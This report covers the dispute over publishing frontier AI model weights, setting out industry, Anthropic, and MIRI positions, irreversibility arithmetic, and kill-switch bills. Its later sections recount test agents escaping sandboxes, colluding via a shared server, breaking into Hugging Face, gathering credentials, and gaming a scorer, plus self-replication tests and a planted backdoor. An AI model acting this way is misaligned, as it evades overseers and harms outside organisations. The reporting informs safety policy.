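# Continuing opposition to the open release of frontier AI model weights

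## What open release means and who still opposes it

Open release is the publication of an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can download the model, run it and change it without asking its developer. Developers have published weights for years, and most of those releases drew little objection. The dispute is over frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and near-frontier models, which trail them by a few months. Much of the AI industry wants developers to stay free to publish these too. Other companies and institutes want safety tests first. A smaller group, which includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigners for a pause in AI development and some biosecurity researchers, thinks that, given what is known today, nobody should publish near-frontier weights.

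### Weights, training and access

A language model consists of its weights and a fairly short program that combines them with a user's text to produce a reply. Developers start with random weights. They have the program guess each next word in an enormous body of text, and after every batch they shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those guesses. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. Once training ends, the weights and the program are enough to run the model, and running it takes far less hardware.

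Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, at a fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model to handle its own record format, while someone else might use the same method to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Anyone who holds the weights can do either, which is why *Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel for the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, treats access to weights as the central question for governance. It treats licence terms as unreliable, since Meta's licence forbade military use of its models and the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

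Most people use AI models as a service. The company keeps the weights on its own machines, and users send it text over the internet and receive the model's reply. Because every request goes through the company, it can filter requests, keep records, close an account or withdraw the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. When someone runs a downloaded model, their requests don't go through the company. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such a model are "effectively meaningless". Whether this strong claim holds depends on how well a developer can build protection into the weights themselves.

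"Open-weight" also differs from "open source". Open-source software can be inspected and rebuilt in full by others, which for AI would require the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe required by the official open-source definition. The distinction matters less in the dispute over safety, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

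### How close the open models are

In early November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has about 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At one byte per weight, the full model would take up about 2.8 terabytes. That is too large for a laptop, but a university, a mid-sized company or anyone willing to rent servers could run it. Moonshot's licence lets users modify and redistribute the model, and requires a separate agreement only from firms that sell access to it and take in more than $20 million a year.

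Kimi K3.1 Pro's main open rivals are also Chinese. In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed Z.ai's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models, along with Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

The gap between open models and the closed frontier is usually measured in months, by how long ago the best closed model reached the open model's score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Such estimates are rough for any single model. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro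 had reached 153.5 five months earlier. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, a span of 11 points, which is wider than the average gap of 8.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about three months for October 2025, and the one-month difference is too small to show that open models are falling further behind. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The lag is longer for hacking skills, at six to seven months according to Epoch's October 2026 estimate.

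The general figures may all be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction held for Epoch's average, the gap would be nearly eight months rather than four. The analysis also cautions that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use open models through outside hosting firms, and a poorly hosted model scores worse than it should.

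Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap since, but the evidence so far comes from its developer, Moonshot. The company reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, so these scores cannot replace an independent index. Moonshot also does not claim parity everywhere. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights.

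Releases of this kind may not continue. China's government has drafted export controls on advanced AI, with a public consultation until 15 November 2026. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* lists the technical thresholds, including a size of two trillion weights or more, which Kimi K3.1 Pro exceeds. China's commerce ministry calls the controls targeted and says most AI technologies would remain eligible for export. Still, China could restrict near-frontier open release before any Western critic does.

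### The industry letter of July 2026

In July 2026, reports spread that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Much of the industry responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it, while Masnick, in his Techdirt series *open weights*, credits Nvidia. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and the list later grew to 273. It includes Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, Google and OpenAI. According to Masnick, Google and OpenAI signed only after attention had turned to their absence.

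The signatories' case is largely economic. They argue that open weights let a small firm or a university build on an advanced model without paying to train one, create competition among developers and cloud providers, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers cannot control a model after releasing it, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still reject prohibition, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. They also consider closed models dangerous, since outsiders cannot see how they fail and a few providers become single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

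The signatories differ most from the critics in those last words. Waiting for demonstrated harm before adopting a rule suits a product that its maker can recall, but the signatories grant that nobody can recall published weights. They do not explain how a protection adopted after the harm would affect copies already in circulation.

Release as the default means that developers may publish their model weights but are not required to. Google and OpenAI signed while keeping their own flagship models closed.

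### Tests before release

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days after it appeared, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply saying that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with much of the letter, including that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

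He disputed the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. For example, he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic-level virus quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deploy even in the best case.

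Amodei wants governments to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment risk is the risk that a model won't pursue the goals its developers intended). He argues that whether open models are more dangerous should be decided from the test results, not beforehand, and that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

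How far this differs from opposition depends on what the tests would find. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called Anthropic's statement ambiguous, pointing out that it endorses open models without dangerous capabilities when the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. Masnick was harsher, writing in his headline that Anthropic merely wants to ban everything that makes open models good. He also noted that the company has never released an open-weight model, so it has a commercial interest in the issue, although the ban it declined to support would have protected it from Chinese competitors.

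The Centre for Future Generations had worked out a more detailed version of this middle position a year earlier. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, with openness in proportion to demonstrated safety:

- Most models would stay freely downloadable, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones.
- A frontier model that exceeds a defined safety threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to credentialed researchers, on the pattern of the medical databases that already vet their users.
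- For other academic work, researchers could use a sandbox, an environment in which they can experiment with a model without obtaining its weights.

Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds. At present each developer decides alone. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, gives the example of gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model. OpenAI delayed the release, fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and judged it no more dangerous than what already existed. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

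The tiered proposal leaves open whether some future models will be too capable for any safe tier. Its three proponents say that withholding such models from most of the world may prove the safest course. At its most permissive, the middle position overlaps with the industry's. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls for American companies to publish weights on a regular schedule, but only after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

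### The hard-line opponents

In this report, a hard-line opponent is someone who, given what is now known, opposes publishing near-frontier weights even if testing were required first. Such a person has to believe that no existing test could justify a release that nobody can undo.

Few organisations make opposition to open weights their cause. When Alexander asked who was leading the side against the industry letter, he answered, "Nobody's admitted to it." Parts of the Trump administration leaned against open weights out of hostility to China but did not ask for a full ban. Some of the letter's supporters suspected the AI safety movement, which Alexander thought reasonable because nobody can permanently align a model that anyone can retrain. But he found that most safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral", and he knew of none that made open weights a main focus of its activism. A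 few had proposed policies that would rule out open weights, which they described as collateral damage. Alexander, who belongs to the movement, is also neutral and would rather wait for a first serious incident than spend political capital on a ban now. He said he was not fully up to date on the whole field, so his account is a well-placed observer's impression rather than a survey.

Worry about open models is much more common than opposition to them. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, a defence of openness, names Hillary Clinton among those who think open models are riskier than equally powerful closed ones. Someone can believe that without wanting anything stricter than Anthropic's tests.

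MIRI fits Alexander's description of collateral damage well. It is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2000. For most of its history it worked on the technical problem of making a very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend. It now argues that nobody is close to solving that problem, that artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) would probably kill everyone, and that governments should agree on an enforced halt to the development of more capable general AI. Its draft agreements for such a halt are hard to reconcile with the open release of near-frontier weights, since any recipient could train them further.

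The campaign groups also focus on training. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international pause on the most powerful general systems until developers can build them safely. Stop AI, a smaller American group known for blockading OpenAI's offices, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Some biosecurity researchers object to the publication of weights itself. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the non-profit SecureBio, and his colleagues argued in 2023 that publishing the weights of future, more capable models would give more people the ability to obtain pandemic agents, however carefully developers had safeguarded the models. This objection is narrower than MIRI's. A developer could in principle meet it by reliably keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of a model and preventing others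 from putting it back, but that would not resolve MIRI's fear of a system that nobody can control.

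## Why published weights cannot be recalled

MIRI's and Esvelt's objections both rely on the premise that a developer cannot take back published weights. MIRI's *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), a submission to the US Commerce Department, calls release "an irreversible action". Supporters of open weights largely accept this. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia, which both signed the industry letter, concede in joint guidance for businesses that safeguards run by a model's provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. How much this loss of control matters depends on what the developer could have done with that control.

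### What the developer gives up

Deleting an upload stops new downloads of the weights from that page, but existing copies still work, and a licence like Kimi K3.1 Pro's lets their holders pass them on. By contrast, a company that serves a closed model knows roughly how many copies exist and can delete them.

Many of the new holders are businesses. The Manhattan Institute points out that any company with servers can offer a published model to its customers, and names Amazon, Microsoft and the specialist hosts Together AI and Fireworks. These hosts can monitor their own customers, and a government could order them to drop a model. That would cut off most ordinary users, but not anyone who runs the model on their own machines, as someone trying to hide their use probably would.

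The developer of a closed model can monitor users' requests, the model's replies and any fine-tuning it offers. MIRI warns that users may still find ways to trick a hosted model faster than its owner can block them, but the owner can respond to the tricks it discovers. Suppose a developer learns a month after release that its model gives usable help with a cyberattack. If the model is closed, the developer can retrain it or add a filter, and every user gets the corrected version with their next request. If the model is open, the developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who has the original can keep using it, and an attacker has no reason to switch.

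This permanence is partly a benefit for honest users. The Entrepreneur opinion piece *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* describes a business that tested a model on hundreds of its own cases before using it to classify documents. If a provider changes a hosted model, the business may have to test it again. Downloaded weights stay the same until the business replaces them.

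People also alter the copies in circulation by fine-tuning, merging and compressing them, and Microsoft and Nvidia warn that any of these can weaken a model's protections without making it worse at its tasks. Some changes are malicious. The security firm ProjectDiscovery showed how easy these are to make by hiding a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger sets it off, in one of Alibaba's small Qwen models. The firm needed only a public dataset and a rented chip. When triggered, the altered model leaked a software project's credentials. A cryptographic signature lets users check that a file matches the one the developer published, but it doesn't stop people from choosing an altered file.

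A company with a closed model can also restrict its use, for instance by reserving risky features for vetted customers. Published weights carry only the restrictions the developer trained into them, and anyone with a copy can remove those by fine-tuning.

The last resort is withdrawal, which Anthropic used in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The measure was blunt, and it shows why some customers would rather hold the weights themselves, but it worked and was temporary. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, it could have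 shut down only its own service.

MIRI mentions two lines of research that might make published weights less permanent. One would produce models that run only on particular chips, and the other would make models hard to fine-tune for dangerous tasks. Developers would have to build in either protection before release. A model that runs only on its maker's chips would also lose many of the benefits of open weights described in the industry letter, since its users would still depend on one supplier.

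### A kill switch for hosted models only

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) shows the difference in legal form. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps after certain incidents, including unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and interference with a shutdown instruction. A company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

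The bill covers a company only if it meets three conditions:

- It operates a model whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices.
- It offers the model to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- It earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous year.

A developer that only publishes files doesn't meet the second condition. A large cloud company that hosts an open model might meet all three, but it could switch off only its own servers. The other duties also assume a company that runs the model. After an emergency order, for example, a company would have to preserve usage records and notify users as far as practicable, but the developer of a downloaded model has no such records and doesn't know who most of the users are.

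In an August interview, Rep. Ted Lieu said the AI Kill Switch bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem" because people "just take them" and change what they want (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The blogger thezvi supports the bill in *AI #179 Part 2*, but objects that open models get special treatment for being unsafe in this way. He also expects supporters of open weights to fear that a later definition will include open models, which would then be unable to comply. That fear has some basis, since the department would have to update the definitions every year and consider, among other things, how a model's weights "are made available". thezvi replies that a government that wanted a de facto ban already has other ways to impose one.

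The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends in early January. A rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, might apply earlier in a model's life. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would allow the suspension of a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If publication counts as deployment, such an order could stop a planned release, but it could not undo a release that had already happened.

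### Leaks

A developer that shares weights with only a limited group can still lose control of them, because a single recipient can make them public. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA-1 to researchers who applied for access, and within weeks someone had posted them online. About a year later an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive said the leak came from an employee of a customer with early access.

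MIRI, which cites both leaks, argues that weights are safer when fewer parties hold them, since each holder could share them or have them stolen. The risk grows quickly with the number of holders. Using an invented figure, if each of 100 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%.

The risk of leaks is a problem for the Centre for Future Generations' proposal to give some frontier models only to credentialed researchers, because Meta shared LLaMA-1 in much the same way. The centre's sandbox avoids this risk because its users never hold the weights. The two leaks are weaker evidence about weights that never leave a developer's own machines. Someone could steal those too, but neither leak involved a break-in at the developer.

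### What waiting is worth

The argument for caution is that publishing weights can't be undone, so a developer who waits can still publish later, with more information. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open in this way option value. Permanence alone doesn't make a release wrong, since the release of a very useful and harmless model would also be permanent.

Suppose a developer can publish now or wait one period, say six months. Let b be the benefit the public gains from having the weights one period earlier, q the chance that the model proves dangerous, and H the lasting harm if a dangerous model is public. Assume for now that waiting reveals the truth, so that a developer who waits publishes a safe model and withholds a dangerous one. Waiting then always costs b, and with probability q it prevents H. On average it prevents harm of q times H, so waiting is the better choice when

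qH > b.

Suppose the benefit of early release, b, is 1 and the probability of harm, q, is 1%. These numbers, like all those below, are only illustrations. If the size of the harm, H, is 1,000, the expected harm is 10, ten times the benefit, and the developer should wait. If H is 50, the expected harm is 0.5, and the developer should publish. The expected harm equals the benefit when H is 100.

The same numbers show why irreversibility matters. If the developer of the first model could withdraw it quickly enough to cut the harm from 1,000 to 50, publishing at once would be the better choice, even though the model would be just as likely to be dangerous. A person can therefore favour releasing a model as a hosted service but oppose publishing its weights, without thinking that publication makes the model more capable.

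The formula's weakest assumption is that waiting reveals whether the model is dangerous. If the developer will publish anyway when waiting reveals nothing, then with H at 1,000, waiting is worthwhile only if it has more than a 10% chance of revealing the truth. This is awkward for MIRI, which holds that no current method can rule out dangerous capabilities in a trained model. If so, six months of today's tests may teach very little. Some of the truth may come out only through release, since MIRI expects wider experimentation to uncover abilities that the developer missed. MIRI can answer that developers should wait for better science instead of a fixed period. In the example, that is worth up to ten periods of delay, because each period forgoes a benefit of 1 and the expected harm is 10. Someone who expects the science to take longer would have to argue instead that the expected harm outweighs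 everything the model would ever do for the public.

Another developer may publish an equally capable model while the first one waits. If this happens near the end of the waiting period, the public misses the benefit for nearly the whole period and still faces the harm. Waiting then makes sense only if the chance of such a release is below 90%, again with H at 1,000. If the rival publishes on the first day, the public gets the benefit and the risk immediately, and the first developer's choice hardly matters. Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind the frontier, so if a single company waits six months, a rival may well publish first. This objection would not apply to a rule that bound every serious developer, so the argument supports collective restraint better than restraint by one company.

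The third assumption, about how fast the model becomes obsolete, is implicit in H, the total harm over the model's whole life. Say a dangerous model does harm of 10 in its first period and less in each later one. If the harm shrinks by 1% per period, the total is 1,000. If it shrinks by 20%, the total is 50. The two values of H used above could therefore describe the same model with only this assumption changed.

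The assumption that published models quickly become obsolete is much safer for some dangers than for others. Harm from hacking might fade fairly quickly, as defenders fix the flaws that an old model can find. Instructions for making a pathogen would not go out of date in the same way, and a single pandemic could do most of the harm in one period. Harm could also grow, because cheaper hardware lets more people run an old model and new methods can make it more capable.

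### The lasting effects of withholding

Supporters of open release can reply that the effects of delay can't be fully reversed either. The Manhattan Institute argues that developers who want a model to download and modify now start with Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek, partly because American companies publish weights too irregularly to plan around. Once a business has built its products on one family of models, it may not switch to a better American model released six months later. Others worry about a lasting concentration of power in the few companies that keep their weights private.

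The formula can include such effects as L, the lasting loss from waiting. The developer should then wait only when qH is greater than b + L. In the example with H at 1,000, L would have to exceed 9 to reverse the result. A loss that large is possible, but much of the loss the Manhattan Institute describes is American market share that another country's developers gain. A US government might count all of this loss. Someone who weighs the interests of the whole world would count much less of it, but the harm from a pandemic or an uncontrollable system would fall on everyone.

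Delay also hinders safety research, regardless of the researchers' nationality. MIRI concedes that open access lets many more outside researchers study how models work and help reduce their risks. It wants other arrangements that would let them continue this work without the weights of more capable models. A sandbox is one such arrangement, but its users can run only the experiments its operator allows.

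## The loss-of-control argument against open release

Permanence matters most if a published model could do great harm, and MIRI's main fear is harm that no user intends. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Applied to open weights, the argument has four steps:

1. Current training does not reliably give a model the goals its developers intended. A model that pursues other goals is misaligned.
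2. A capable misaligned model needs containment: someone has to limit what it can reach, watch what it does and stop it if necessary.
3. Publication hands the model to many people, some of whom will not contain it.
4. Published weights also give others a base for building stronger systems.

The argument concerns future models more than present ones. In its 2024 submission to the Commerce Department, MIRI granted that AI systems at the time were probably too limited to cause a catastrophe. But because nobody can rule out unexpected abilities in later models, MIRI feared that a developer might unknowingly release a dangerous one.

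### Why MIRI expects unintended goals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives MIRI's reasons for distrusting current training methods. Training sets a model's weights automatically, and the result is largely opaque even to the people who ran the training. When ordinary software malfunctions, a programmer can look for the faulty line, but nobody can write a chosen goal into a model's weights by hand or say with any certainty how the model will act in situations that differ from its training.

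Different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. If developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, the model may come to aim at writing good code or at passing the tests by any available means. The two goals look alike until the model finds a way to cheat on the tests.

Scher and colleagues also base their argument on developers' failures at easier problems. Despite developers' efforts, users can still trick frontier models into giving forbidden answers, and the models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only once a system is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Such a system might wipe out humanity deliberately, to prevent people from building competitors, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

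They call these general intuitions and do not claim to defend them fully. Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks, because tricking a model into giving a forbidden answer shows that its training has failed under pressure, not that it has aims of its own. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, calls the book's central thesis unproven and lists three questions it leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

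People outside MIRI share this worry, though most are less certain. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. The case against open release can also start from a weaker claim than MIRI's, namely that training sometimes produces capable models that do seriously unintended things.

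### The number of holders

How well anyone contains a model depends on who runs it. Suppose that n people or organisations hold the weights, and that each independently has a chance p per year of running the model dangerously, for example by giving it free access to the internet and leaving it unsupervised. The chance that none of them does so is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is

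1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose the chance that any one holder loses control of its model in a given year, p, is 0.1%. With three holders, such as three companies with similar closed models, the chance that at least one loses control is 0.3% a year. With 1,000 holders, it is 63%. To bring it back to 0.3%, each of the 1,000 would have to be more than 300 times as careful as each of the three companies. The inputs here and in the variations below are invented.

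The holders are not independent, because they all run copies of the same weights and so share any dangerous flaw in the model. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a flaw, and that each holder's yearly chance of a dangerous run is 1% if the flaw exists and zero otherwise. The average chance per holder is still 0.1%. But with 1,000 holders, the chance of at least one dangerous run is about 10%, rather than the 63% it would be if they were independent, because a model without the flaw is safe however many people have it. With three holders the chance is still about 0.3%, so going from three to 1,000 multiplies the risk by 34 instead of 211. The outcome is worse if the flaw does exist, however, because about ten of the 1,000 holders will then have a dangerous run within a year.

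Holders also differ in how likely they are to run a model dangerously. For a hospital that uses a model to sort records on an isolated server, the probability is close to zero. At the other extreme, an anonymous developer in 2023 set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It caused no serious damage. If one of 1,000 holders is sure to run the model dangerously and the rest never will, the average probability is again 0.1%, but a dangerous run is now certain. The risk therefore depends mostly on how many reckless people there are, and a developer who publishes weights cannot exclude them.

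The calculation may also understate the risk from the three companies. A large developer runs a new model thousands of times, sometimes with safeguards switched off for testing, and any of those runs could go wrong. If each company's p is 10% and everyone is again treated as independent, the chance that at least one company has a dangerous run is 27% a year before any weights are published. Adding 1,000 outside holders at 0.1% each raises the chance of a dangerous run to 73%, so publication still makes a large difference, though much of the danger exists without it.

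Finally, a dangerous run might not become a disaster. If 1,000 holders each have a 0.1% chance of a dangerous run per year, and one in 100 of those runs grows into something that people cannot stop, the yearly chance of a disaster is about 1%. That is still very high for a catastrophe, but one in 100 may be far too pessimistic for operators with little hardware.

### Small operators and self-replication

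Most holders of open weights have little computing power. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Together, those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, less than half of what Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up at one byte per weight. Someone with 16 chips could run smaller models, but not the largest open ones at any useful scale.

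Such an operator would also struggle to build a stronger system, since frontier development takes thousands of chips. In a footnote to his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander writes that he objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because people then expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone become their own frontier laboratory. Today, he writes, people with open weights can use a model but not improve on it. This is a little too strong, because fine-tuning can improve a model at particular tasks. But it does suggest that the fear of others building stronger systems from open weights applies mainly to companies and governments that have many chips and lack a good model, a far smaller group than everyone who can download the weights.

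A model that could obtain computing power for itself would not be limited by its operator's hardware. Researchers therefore watch for self-replication, in which a model copies its weights to other machines and runs there. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for the necessary skills with a benchmark called RepliBench. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

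The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud provider. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. In the real world, a model would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing, which AISI thought unlikely for the models of 2025. AISI had no evidence of a model spontaneously attempting to replicate itself. It says a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but success at all of them would not guarantee that it could.

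In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told small open-weight models to break into deliberately vulnerable test servers and copy themselves there. The best model succeeded in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He also doubted that a model could send 100 gigabytes through a company's network to each new machine unnoticed. Copying Kimi K3.1 Pro would mean sending about 28 times as much.

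Models are getting better at replicating themselves when instructed to and under easy conditions, but there is little sign so far that they would do so unprompted. The most capable models are also the hardest to move unnoticed because they are so large. But publishing a model's weights removes one obstacle to replication that RepliBench tests, which is obtaining those weights.

### The Hugging Face incident

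In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, escaped their developer's controls on real computer systems. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, and it had applied weaker safeguards to them than it applies to its products. It ran each agent in a sandbox without general internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found flaws in an internal server that the sandboxes shared, used the server as a message board and a route to the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

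OpenAI also gave outsiders access to the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days investigating on OpenAI's premises, and describe the inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board to help one another cheat, including about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

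The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Within hours they had found a way to generate the answers without solving the tasks, but many wrongly reasoned that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198.

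This supports MIRI's account of training fairly well. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' abilities, but the agents pursued a passing score. The company found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had reinforced it. The evidence for MIRI's larger fear is weaker. The agents were not trying to take power from people, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some agents described the attack in their reasoning as unethical and took no part, but others stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access for the group, behaviour that would be dangerous in a more capable system.

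OpenAI found the agents' activity after an alert on 19 July and began stopping the test runs. It later paused some training of models intended for release and delayed its largest planned training run. It also quarantined the research model's weights, which it could not have done if they had been published.

OpenAI also found that giving a model the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure on the same test by more than a factor of 100. People who download a model have to set up such protections themselves, and a reckless user can leave them out. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to have comparable capabilities soon.

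The agents in this incident ran on closed models, so it also counts against trusting closed developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. As early as late May, one OpenAI team had seen an agent use the message board, as well as unauthorized internet access, but the leaders who handled a related server failure in July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. OpenAI now claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The outside investigators did not check this claim because their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

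Other closed models have behaved similarly. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, on 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers from a cyber test. In 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The 8% rate is far above the 0.1% in the example of the holders, but it is a rate per run in a deliberately permissive test, while the 0.1% is per holder per year.

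CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* identifies the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left these models connected to the internet. They had not tried to escape, and one stopped when it recognised that it was connected.

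These cases show that supervision can fail at well-funded institutions but is still worth having, because each operator eventually found the problem and could stop the runs. A private operator with one rented server might have no security team and no interest in looking for problems.

### If nobody's superintelligence is safe

MIRI does not think closed developers would handle superintelligence any better. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, a company that builds a superintelligence and keeps its weights private endangers everyone as much as one that publishes them. On this view, open release is a secondary problem because it adds to a danger that exists without it.

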